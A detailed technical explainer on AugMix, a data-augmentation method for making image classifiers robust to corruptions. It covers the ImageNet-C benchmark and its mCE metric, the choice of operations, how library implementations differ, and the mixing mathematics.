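# AugMix: mixing random augmentation chains and training for consistent predictions

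## The problem AugMix addresses and how corruption robustness is measured

AugMix is a method for training image classifiers to keep working on images damaged in ways that never occurred in training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) presented it in *AugMix* as an addition to ordinary training. It makes randomly altered copies of each training photograph and penalises the network when its predictions differ between copies. AugMix targets everyday damage such as sensor noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Researchers call each of these a corruption, meaning a change to a test image that leaves its class recognisable.

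### Classifiers, cross-entropy and data augmentation

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the list has 1,000 classes. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and the error rate is the share of images predicted wrongly.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for one image equals $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) explains that the average loss over the training set reaches zero only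 when the network puts all its probability on the correct class for every training image. This condition does not determine how the network behaves on other images.

Data augmentation narrows the gap a little. Before each training step, a program alters the images in ways that should not change their class, and keeps the labels. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) describes this as teaching a network invariances, such as that a dog is still a dog when it faces the other way. Choosing the alterations takes some knowledge of the data. Horizontal flips help on small colour photographs but not on handwritten digits, because a mirrored digit may no longer be a digit. The standard ImageNet recipe, as listed in *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), consists of random crops, changes of scale and aspect ratio, and horizontal flips, none of which resembles fog or noise.

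### Why accurate networks fail on damaged images

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that modern classifiers in 2019 misclassified 22% of the usual ImageNet test images and 64% of the images in ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of them. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found a similar increase for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network usually used for tests in this field. Its error rose from 23.9% on uncorrupted images to 60.8% on ImageNet-C.

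Blur also raises a network's loss. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) tested an older network, VGG-16, on ImageNet photographs and on defocused copies of them. Its average cross-entropy was 1.21 on the sharp images, 2.65 under moderate blur and 3.87 under strong blur. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 30%, 7% and 2% for the correct class.

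People recognize objects in degraded images much better than neural networks do. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed human observers degraded images for a fifth of a second each and gave three well-known networks the same task. The humans were more robust to nearly all of the twelve kinds of degradation, so the images usually still contained the information needed to name the object.

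In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest that networks fail on corrupted images because ordinary training gives them no reason to be robust, though they concede that the problem is far from understood. Natural photographs contain many patterns that correlate with the class, and a network can use any of them. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet images filtered to keep only the finest detail. The remaining patterns were almost invisible to humans, yet the networks classified more than half of the images correctly. Noise, compression and bad weather easily destroy fine detail and local texture, so a network that depends on these features fails even though the object's shape is intact.

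### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C

The standard test of corruption robustness comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produces 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million test images in total. The corruptions fall into four families. The percentages below are error rates, averaged over the five severities, for AlexNet, the 2012 network that the benchmark uses as its reference.

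| Family | Corruptions and AlexNet's error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelate 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the image. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image, so each photograph gets a different pattern of fog, for example.

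Under the benchmark's rules, researchers may train on ImageNet and any other data, including other distortions such as uniform noise, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen, and training on the test corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supplied four additional corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

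CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to two collections of 32×32-pixel photographs, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each has 10,000 test images, and experiments on them take much less compute. All three benchmarks cover only degraded image quality. A separate test set, ImageNet-R, covers changes of style, such as a painting of a dog instead of a photograph.

### Corruption error and mCE

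Averaging raw error rates over the 15 corruptions would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error on $c$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

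$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers multiply both by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, lower is better, and a network worse than AlexNet can score above 100.

An mCE of 80 means that a network's error rate is, on average across corruptions, 80% of AlexNet's, not that the network gets 80% of the images wrong. For example, AlexNet fails on 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of images with altered brightness. A network with a corruption error of exactly 80 on every corruption would fail on 70.9% (0.80 × 88.6) and 45.2% (0.80 × 56.5) of them. AlexNet's average error over all 15 corruptions is 78.9%, so this network's average is about 63%. On the CIFAR versions, researchers don't divide by AlexNet's error, so a score of 12 means 12% error.

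A network can also have a low mCE either because it loses little accuracy on corrupted images or because it was very accurate on clean ones to begin with. In the benchmark's first results, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, yet corruption adds slightly more to its error. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to roughly 61% on corrupted ones, about 37 points, while AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 78.9%, about 35 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Judging a training method by its mCE therefore requires knowing its clean error too.

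The measure is still in use, with some adjustments. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images, but replaces AlexNet with a newer reference model, so its scores are not comparable with older ones. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely, which suggests that a perfect score on the full benchmark is impossible.

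Scores have improved a lot since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, for a simple classifier on top of a seven-billion-parameter network. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, though several kinds of noise and blur still degrade their performance. They are presumably robust because their enormous training sets already contain corrupted images. AugMix addresses the harder case of a network that learns from a limited set of mostly clean photographs.

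### Why training on the corruptions was not the answer

Adding noisy and blurred images to the training set works very well for the exact corruptions included, but not for others. Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one type of distortion, to sort images into 16 broad classes. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

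Training on more types of distortion did not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on a range of distortions, leaving one type of noise out of each network's training. Both did well on everything in their training data but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets above 70%. The paper argues that nobody can train on every possible distortion because the list has no end.

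The evidence on blur is more mixed than citations of it usually suggest. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned the trained VGG-16 on a mixture of sharp and defocused images. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the five most probable. Accuracy under strong defocus rose from 61.0% to 87.0%, and accuracy under camera shake, which was not in the training mixture, rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. But accuracy under horizontal motion blur fell from 83.3% to 80.7%. Training on one blur can therefore improve accuracy on some other blurs but not all, and it is hard to predict which.

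Training a network on one corruption can make it less accurate on others. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the patterns each corruption alters. Random noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a network trained on it learns to rely on coarse structure. Fog and low contrast alter that coarse structure, so the network gets worse on them. Even when Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog dropped from 74% to 46%.

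Training on noise can improve robustness to other kinds of corruption. Shortly after AugMix appeared, Rusak and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of a carefully tuned strength, leaving half of each batch clean. Accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, though the network still misclassified more than half of those images. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise, which may explain part of the disagreement.

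### The predecessors of AugMix and the procedure in outline

Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, an augmentation method designed to raise accuracy on clean images, also improved robustness to nearly every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. They attributed this to the diversity of its alterations.

AutoAugment, by Cubuk and colleagues, finds good sequences of simple image operations through an automated search that takes about 15,000 GPU hours for ImageNet. AugMix borrows most of those operations but chooses them at random instead of searching. Mixup, by Zhang and colleagues, blends two different training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled "70% cat, 30% dog". AugMix also blends images, but only versions of the same photograph, and it keeps the original label.

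AugMix starts from a clean image, meaning a training photograph after the ordinary cropping and flipping, and sends it through three separate chains. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating or shearing, one after another. AugMix averages the three results pixel by pixel with random weights, then averages that blend with the clean image, again in a random proportion. It repeats this with new random choices to make a second augmented version. The network predicts class probabilities for the clean image and both augmented versions. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a fixed number, lambda, times a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which grows as the three predictions move apart.

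## Choosing the operations and excluding the test corruptions

AugMix builds its chains from nine operations. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list from AutoAugment and removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions in ImageNet-C, because training on those corruptions would inflate the test score. An operation that changes what the picture shows would also teach the network a wrong label.

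### The nine operations

A digital image stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Four of the operations change these values and leave every pixel in place:

- Autocontrast stretches the values in each colour channel until the darkest is 0 and the brightest is 255.
- Equalize respaces the values in each channel so that dark, medium and bright ones occur about equally often.
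- Posterize keeps only the first few of the eight bits in each value. With four bits, a channel has 16 possible values instead of 256, and smooth gradients turn into flat bands.
- Solarize inverts every value at or above a threshold, replacing $v$ with $255 - v$, so the brightest areas turn dark.

The other five move the pixels:

- Rotate turns the picture around its centre.
- Shear in x slides each row sideways in proportion to its distance from the top, which turns a rectangle into a parallelogram. Shear in y does the same to the columns.
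- Translate in x shifts the whole picture left or right, and translate in y shifts it up or down.

Moving the pixels leaves empty areas at the edges, which the program fills with a flat colour, usually black or grey.

### How severity becomes degrees, pixels and bits

The user sets one maximum severity for all operations, usually on a scale that ends at 10. Each time AugMix applies an operation, it draws a new level at random, with equal probability for every value up to the maximum. It then converts the level into the unit of that operation. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.utils.augmentation_primitives* (2021), adapted from AugMix for the training library Composer, contains a full set of conversions. For a level $\ell$ and an image $W$ pixels wide, they are:

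$$\text{degrees} = \lfloor 3\ell \rfloor \qquad \text{shear} = 0.03\,\ell \qquad \text{shift} = \lfloor \ell W/30 \rfloor$$

$$\text{bits kept} = 4 - \lfloor 0.4\,\ell \rfloor \qquad \text{solarize threshold} = 256 - \lfloor 25.6\,\ell \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and vertical shifts use the height instead of the width. For rotations, shears and shifts, a virtual coin flip decides the direction. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, the formulas give these values:

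| Operation | At level 2 | Strongest with maximum 3 | Strongest with maximum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 6° | 8° | 29° |
| Shear | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Translate | 14 pixels | 22 pixels | 74 pixels |
| Posterize | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Solarize | threshold 205 | threshold 180 | threshold 1 |

A shear of 0.09 moves the bottom row by about 20 pixels relative to the top row. A solarize threshold of 1 turns almost the whole image into a negative.

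Some operations are strong even at low severity. Autocontrast and equalize have no adjustable strength, so the code applies them in full at every level. Posterize leaves at most 16 values per channel even at the lowest level. Composer, torchvision and timm, three libraries that include AugMix, all set the maximum level to 3 by default. Hendrycks and colleagues give rotations of 2° and −15° as examples of varying severity, but with these formulas −15° requires a level of at least 5.

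The random draw is easy to overlook when reimplementing the method. timm, a popular PyTorch library of image models, originally applied every operation at the maximum severity. With a maximum of 3, every rotation would be exactly 9° clockwise or anticlockwise. Norman Mu, a co-author of AugMix, reported the error under the username normster in *[BUG] AugMix* and apologised that the paper and code had not been clearer. The later timm code, in Wightman's (2019) *AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix, and 3-Augment for PyTorch*, draws the level uniformly by default. Adding `mstd` to the configuration replaces this with a normal distribution centred on the maximum.

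The same severity number can also set different strengths in different libraries. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* divides each range into ten evenly spaced steps, starting from zero. A severity of 3 selects among the first three, so the possible rotations are 0°, 3.3° and 6.7°. With a severity of 1, the only step is zero, so rotate, shear and translate do nothing. In timm, the largest shift is 45% of the image's width instead of a third. Wightman notes that Google's repositories contain several scales for posterize, and on some of them a higher level produces a weaker effect. Anyone copying a severity from a paper should therefore check the resulting degrees, pixels and bits.

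### The exclusion rule

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded five of AutoAugment's operations: contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of the image. They also used no operations that add noise or blur. They made these choices so that the network would encounter the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions only at test time, as the benchmark's rules require.

The five removed operations overlap with the test to different degrees. Brightness and contrast share names with two of the 15 test corruptions. Sharpness blurs the image when its factor is below 1, so it can imitate the blur corruptions. Color changes saturation, which is one of the benchmark's four additional corruptions for tuning, not one of the 15. Cutout has no direct counterpart in either group, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain only that the removed operations may overlap with the test. They excluded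 more operations than matching names would require, but kept autocontrast and equalize, which both alter contrast. A permitted operation may still produce images that look like a corruption.

The rule against training on test corruptions covers ImageNet-C but not its companion, ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P consists of short videos in which a photograph gradually changes, and it measures how often a model's prediction flips from one frame to the next. Two of its ten kinds of change are translation and rotation, which AugMix uses in training. AugMix's results on those two therefore do not measure robustness to unseen changes, although its predictions also became steadier under changes it does not use in training, such as motion blur.

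AugMix excludes the test corruptions from training to keep the evaluation valid, not to improve the classifier. A company that wants its product to work in poor light has good reason to train on changes in brightness, but it can't cite the resulting ImageNet-C score as evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions.

### The same rule for the baselines

A comparison is fair only if the competing methods follow the same rule, and ordinary AutoAugment does not. In PyTorch's code, seven of AutoAugment's 25 pairs of operations for ImageNet include color, contrast or sharpness. Two of those seven include contrast, which is one of the test corruptions. For CIFAR-10, ten of the 25 pairs include color, contrast, brightness or sharpness.

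Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment and called the result AutoAugment*. Because AutoAugment's search selected its operations together, the reduced version is no longer the policy that the search found. Its score may understate what full AutoAugment achieves in ordinary use and should not be presented as a score for the full method.

A second baseline, Random AutoAugment*, avoids this problem because it involves no search. It applies a randomly chosen policy to each image, using AugMix's operations with a random severity for each operation. It resembles RandAugment, another successor of AutoAugment, but RandAugment tunes a single severity for all operations.

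The third adjustment was to Patch Gaussian, a method that adds Gaussian noise to a randomly chosen part of each training image. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so Hendrycks and colleagues substituted uniform noise, which the benchmark's rules explicitly allow, and called the result Patch Uniform. They tried 30 combinations of settings when tuning it.

### Library defaults that break the rule

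Most people who use AugMix today get it from a library, and three common libraries include forbidden operations by default. Each uses 13 operations, the nine permitted ones plus brightness, color, contrast and sharpness.

In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, the `all_ops` option controls which operations are used. Its default is `True`, according to the documentation. Setting `all_ops=False` restores the nine operations.

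Composer's `augmentation_set` option defaults to `"all"`. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.augmix.augmix* (2022) wrongly defines this set as all the augmentations from the paper. Composer's method card for AugMix correctly describes the set as incompatible with evaluation on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Setting `augmentation_set="safe"` avoids the problem. The third choice, `"original"`, also contains the four forbidden operations.

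The October 2024 version of timm has the same problem, although Wightman marked the four extra operations "not in paper" in the code. Users normally select AugMix in timm with a short text such as `augmix-m3-w3`, which sets the severity and the width. That text has no option for the list of operations, so restoring the rule takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from timm.data.auto_augment import augmix_ops, AugMixAugment

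ops = augmix_ops(
    magnitude=3,
    hparams={"magnitude_std": float("inf")},
    transforms=[
        "AutoContrast", "Equalize",
        "PosterizeIncreasing", "SolarizeIncreasing",
        "Rotate", "ShearX", "ShearY",
        "TranslateXRel", "TranslateYRel",
    ],
)
augmix = AugMixAugment(ops, alpha=1.0, width=3, depth=-1)
```

The first two arguments matter as much as the list. Without `magnitude=3`, the function uses a severity of 10. Without the infinite `magnitude_std`, it applies every operation at full severity, which is the error Mu reported.

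KerasCV's *aug mix* avoids this problem by sampling only permitted operations. Its default severity is 0.3 instead of 3, so a value copied from another library needs converting.

Each draw has a 4 in 13 chance of selecting one of the extra, forbidden operations. With three chains of one to three operations, about 87% of augmented images pass through at least one of the four, and about 62% pass through brightness or contrast. Some of these changes are too weak to matter because their severity is random. Any inflation of the score is probably largest on the brightness and contrast corruptions, which make up two of the 15 terms in mCE.

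AugMix's original published code also includes the four operations, which multiply brightness, contrast and so on by a factor, where 1 means no change. As MosaicML describes, the lowest severity setting in that code is one of the most destructive. A maximum severity of 1 produces factors between about 0.12 and 0.28, leaving an image with at most 28% of its contrast, while a maximum of 3 produces factors between 0.12 and 0.64. At either setting the contrast operation always lowers contrast, much as the ImageNet-C corruption does. MosaicML replaced this severity scale in the `"all"` set but kept it in `"original"`.

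### Operations that change the class

An operation that isn't among the test corruptions can still be a bad choice if it makes an image look like a member of another class, because the original label is then wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call this manifold intrusion, a term from earlier work on mixup. The manifold is the set of realistic images, and the altered image intrudes on the part that belongs to another class.

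Their example is a photograph of a bird and a copy with a different distribution of colours. The shape and posture are the same, but the new plumage could belong to another species. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, and colour is often what separates two of them. In AugMix, the copy could have the wrong label, and the consistency loss would also reward the network for giving the same prediction for both birds, in effect training it to ignore the plumage.

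Which operations are safe depends on the classes. The AutoAugment policies in PyTorch's code are some indirect evidence of this, since colour inversion appears in 12 of the 25 pairs of operations for a dataset of house-number photographs but in only three of the 25 for ImageNet. Inverting the colours makes a goldfinch hard to recognise but doesn't change which digit a photograph shows. AugMix leaves out colour inversion, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention it among the operations they removed. AugMix does keep solarize, which has almost the same effect at a very low threshold.

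Severity matters as well, since a strong enough operation can erase the class from an image that still carries its label. Wightman notes that one pair of operations in an AutoAugment policy produces a completely black image under one version of posterize, because the setting keeps zero bits.

### Auditing an operation list

These checks apply to any list of operations and any test set:

1. Print the list that the training program actually uses. Composer's description of its default set shows that documentation can be wrong.
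2. Compare the list with the names of the test corruptions, and remove every match.
3. Apply each remaining operation to a few images at both ends of its range. This reveals overlaps that the names hide, such as sharpness acting as blur, and shows whether people can still recognise the class.
4. Inspect the rest of the training pipeline, including random colour changes, blur or noise applied before or after AugMix. If training starts from an existing network, find out which augmentations its developers used.
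5. Give every baseline the same restrictions, and mark the modified ones in the results.
6. Repeat the comparison for each additional test set. The nine operations of AugMix pass for ImageNet-C but not for ImageNet-P.

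## Building an augmented image from random chains

Hendrycks and colleagues use the name AugmentAndMix for the part of AugMix that builds images. It turns one clean image into one augmented image of the same size, and the training program runs it twice on every clean image.

### The procedure step by step

Three settings control the procedure. Width is the number of chains, three by default. Depth is the number of operations in a chain, which by default varies at random from one to three. Alpha controls how uneven the random weights tend to be, and its default is 1. With these defaults, AugmentAndMix works as follows:

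1. Draw three mixing weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, from a Dirichlet(1,1,1) distribution. None is negative, and they sum to one.
2. For the first chain, draw a depth of one, two or three with equal probability. Then draw that many operations from the list of nine. Each draw uses the full list, so the same operation can occur twice.
3. Apply these operations to the clean image one after another. Each operation draws its own severity.
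4. Build the other two chains in the same way. Each starts again from the clean image, not from the previous chain's result.
5. Multiply the result of each chain by its mixing weight and add the three together, pixel by pixel. The sum is the blend.
6. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(1,1) distribution.
7. Return $m$ times the clean image plus $(1-m)$ times the blend.

If $x$ is the clean image and $c_i(x)$ is the result of chain $i$, the augmented image is

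$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

For step 2, the published pseudocode instead draws three operations for every chain and then chooses at random whether to use the first one, the first two or all three. The probabilities are the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues also considered alpha compositing, which graphics programs use to layer partly transparent images, but chose plain averaging because it is simpler. They call step 7 a skip connection, after the links in a neural network that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

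### One pixel worked through

Suppose one colour channel of one pixel has the value 100 in the clean image. The first chain rotates the image and moves a brighter area with the value 160 to this position. The second chain shifts the image sideways and brings in a darker area with the value 40. The third chain applies solarize with a threshold of 200, which leaves the value at 100 because it is below the threshold.

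With mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend has the value

$$0.5 \times 160 + 0.3 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 100 = 112$$

and with $m = 0.4$ the augmented image has the value

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 112 = 107.2$$

The same four random numbers apply to every pixel and colour channel. Multiplying them out gives a share of 40% for the clean image and 30%, 18% and 12% for the three chains. Because the shares sum to one, each new value always lies between the lowest and highest of the four original values, here 40 and 160, so it stays within the valid range of 0 to 255.

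### The Dirichlet and Beta distributions

Drawing the three mixing weights from Dirichlet(1,1,1) is like breaking a stick of length one at two points chosen uniformly at random and using the lengths of the pieces as the weights. Every possible split has the same probability density, whether it is nearly even, such as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, or lopsided, such as 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.

AugMix draws $m$ from Beta(1,1), which makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

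Each mixing weight averages one third, since nothing distinguishes the three chains. Most individual draws are far from even, though. Crowdmath (2018), in *The Broken Stick Project*, a report on research by high-school students, includes a short proof that gives the average length of the longest piece. Call the lengths $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3$. Then

$$(s_1 - s_2) + 2(s_2 - s_3) + 3s_3 = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1$$

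The three terms on the left are themselves distributed like the pieces of a randomly broken stick, so each averages 1/3. The shortest piece therefore averages 1/9. On average, the middle piece is 1/6 longer than the shortest, and the longest is 1/3 longer than the middle one, so the middle piece averages 5/18 and the longest 11/18, or about 0.61.

A typical blend therefore has one dominant chain, one that is clearly visible and one that is faint. In three quarters of cases, a single chain supplies more than half of the blend. This follows from the classical broken-stick result that the three pieces can form a triangle with probability 1/4, since they can do so only if no piece is longer than half the stick.

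### What the default settings imply

The clean image has weight $m$, which averages one half. The three chains share the remaining weight, so each averages one sixth of the final image. Drawing all four weights from one Dirichlet distribution would have been simpler, but the clean image's weight would then have averaged only a quarter.

These are averages, and single images vary a lot. The clean image makes up more than half of the result in 50% of augmented images, one chain does in about 17%, and no component does in the remaining 33%. The clean image contributes less than a tenth in one image out of ten. A single chain contributes more than 90% in only about one image in a thousand.

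Nine operations give 9 possible chains of depth one, 81 of depth two and 729 of depth three, or 819 in total. Each depth has a probability of one third, so a particular chain of depth one, such as a single rotation, has a 1 in 27 chance of being drawn, while a particular chain of depth three has a 1 in 2,187 chance. Some chains have the same effect as shorter ones. For example, applying autocontrast twice in a row gives the same result as applying it once.

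Three chains give about 549 million combinations, or about 92 million if their order doesn't matter. Severities, directions and weights are random too, so a network practically never sees the same augmented image twice.

About three quarters of chains contain at least one of the five operations that move pixels. Nearly every augmented image therefore overlays displaced copies of the same object and looks something like a double exposure. The displaced copies are often faint, and at very low severity the displacement can be too small to notice.

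### Changing alpha and width

AugMix draws the mixing weights from Dirichlet(α,α,α) and $m$ from Beta(α,α). For any α, the clean image has an average weight of one half and each chain one sixth. Alpha changes only how far individual draws stray from those averages.

| Alpha | Average of the largest mixing weight | Range of the middle half of $m$ values | Images with $m$ below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
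| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.58 | almost none |

A very high alpha makes every augmented image one half the clean image and one sixth the output of each chain, which removes one source of variety. With an alpha close to zero, each augmented image is almost exactly one of its four components, the clean image half of the time and each chain's output one time in six.

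Composer's method card incorrectly describes an alpha of 1 as "performing no mixing with the original image". With that setting, MosaicML's published Composer code draws $m$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and mixes in the clean image accordingly.

Changing the width does alter the averages for the chains. With $k$ chains, each averages $1/(2k)$ of the final image, and the largest mixing weight averages

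$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

When alpha is 1, the largest chain weight averages 0.75 for two chains and 0.46 for five. With a width of 1, AugMix blends the clean image with a single chain. With a very large width, the blends become similar because each averages many random chains, whose differences cancel out. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the mean corruption error on ImageNet changed little when they varied width, depth and alpha.

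### Why the chains are short and blended

Earlier augmentation methods composed more operations to get more varied images. Each operation works on the output of the previous one, so the damage accumulates. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a long sequence of operations whose results drift further from the original until they look unrealistic, but they do not measure how quickly this happens.

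The settings from the previous section show how the drift arises. On an image 224 pixels wide, with a maximum severity of 3, one translation moves the picture by at most 22 pixels. Three in the same direction can move it by 66 pixels, pushing almost 30% of it out of the frame. Posterize at its strongest leaves eight values per colour channel, and a later equalize spreads them over the full range, which makes faint bands conspicuous. Later operations cannot restore the parts of the picture or the colour values that earlier ones removed.

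Limiting the depth to three keeps this damage small but also limits the variety. AugMix recovers variety by blending several short chains. Subtracting the clean image from both sides of the formula for the augmented image shows why blending is gentler than composing:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} - x = (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\bigl(c_i(x) - x\bigr)$$

The change to each pixel is a weighted average of the chains' changes, multiplied by $1-m$. It never exceeds the largest change from any one chain, however many chains there are, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. In the worked example, the chains change the pixel by +60, −60 and 0. Their weighted average is +12, and multiplying by $1-m = 0.6$ gives +7.2.

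Blending also protects against a chain that makes the object unrecognisable, because the other two chains and the clean image usually still show it. A network trained on single unblended chains would have to learn from the ruined image alone, and such networks make more errors on corrupted images.

The argument for blending is only that the object remains recognisable, so the original label is still correct. The blended image can look unrealistic even when its pixel values are close to the original's. For example, it may contain three faint, tilted copies of the same dog, which a camera would produce only by double exposure. Averaging displaced copies also softens fine detail, somewhat as a blur does.

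### The difference from Mixup

Mixup, which blends two different training images and their labels, also draws its random weight from a Beta distribution. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, it trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the random weight, not the $\lambda$ that multiplies AugMix's consistency loss. The label has to be mixed because the image contains two objects, and neither class alone describes it.

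Under the same rule, AugMix can keep the original image's label. All four components of an augmented image have the label $y$, and their shares sum to one, so mixing the labels in those shares returns $y$. This holds only if every operation preserves the class.

Mixup's blend of two photographs can also resemble a third class. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work that adapts the mixing weights to prevent this.

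The two methods also tend to use different values of alpha. The example code in Keras' *MixUp augmentation for image classification* sets alpha to 0.2, and at that value about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph. AugMix can use a stronger mixture because every component shows the same object.

### Cropping and flipping come first

Cropping and flipping come before AugMix, so all the chains and the clean image show the same part of the photograph in the same orientation. If each chain had its own crop and flip, the blend could lay a dog facing left over a dog facing right, or a close-up of its head over its whole body.

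The order matters less for a program that uses AugmentAndMix without the consistency loss. Composer's method card recommends applying AugMix after the standard resizing and cropping, but one of its examples flips the image after AugMix. This does no harm because Composer omits the consistency loss, and mirroring a finished blend gives the same kind of image as blending mirrored components. With the consistency loss, a separate random flip for each version would also train the network to make similar predictions for mirrored images, an invariance that AugMix does not otherwise train.

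### Normalising before or after blending

Before an image enters the network, the training program normalises it. It subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. This step can come before or after the blending, because the shares $a_i$ of the four components $z_i$ sum to one:

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i z_i\right) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

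With a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, for example, the pixel with the value 107.2 becomes −0.213 in either order. The augmentation operations must still come before normalisation, because posterize and solarize operate on values from 0 to 255.

MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.augmentations.augmix._implementation* (2023) normalises each component before blending. PyTorch and MosaicML blend before normalisation and store the result as whole numbers, so 107.2 becomes 107, a difference too small to matter. The equation would fail for preprocessing other than simple subtraction and division, such as gamma correction, which brightens dark pixels more than light ones.

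### Which image m multiplies

In the paper, $m$ is the weight of the clean image. The implementations in timm (Wightman, 2019, *auto_augment.py*) and from MIT and MosaicML instead multiply the blend by $m$ and the clean image by $1-m$. With the numbers from the worked example, their code would return $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 112 = 104.8$ instead of 107.2.

The two versions produce the same images with the same probabilities, because Beta(α,α) is symmetric around one half and a value of 0.4 is as likely as 0.6. They differ if the Beta distribution's two parameters are unequal, which MIT's code allows. For example, Beta(2,1) has an average of two thirds, which would be the clean image's average share in the paper's formula but the blend's average share in MIT's code.

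### Variations that do change the images

Libraries also differ in chain depth, which affects the result. According to Keras' *AugMix layer*, the depth varies from zero to three, so a chain can contain no operations. If all four depths are equally likely, a quarter of the chains return the clean image unchanged, which raises that image's average share of the final mix from one half to five eighths.

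The Keras layer also applies the same operations to every image in a batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. A batch of 256 images therefore shares three chains, whereas the original method independently draws three for each image, or 768 in total. PyTorch's version also shares chains across the images if a program passes it a whole batch at once, although it still draws separate weights for each image. Most training programs avoid this problem because they apply it to one image at a time.

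Wightman's code includes a faster mode, off by default, that adds the chains to the clean image one by one instead of building the blend first. It should give the same result, but Wightman notes that the output differs by more than rounding error and that the mode is not well tested.

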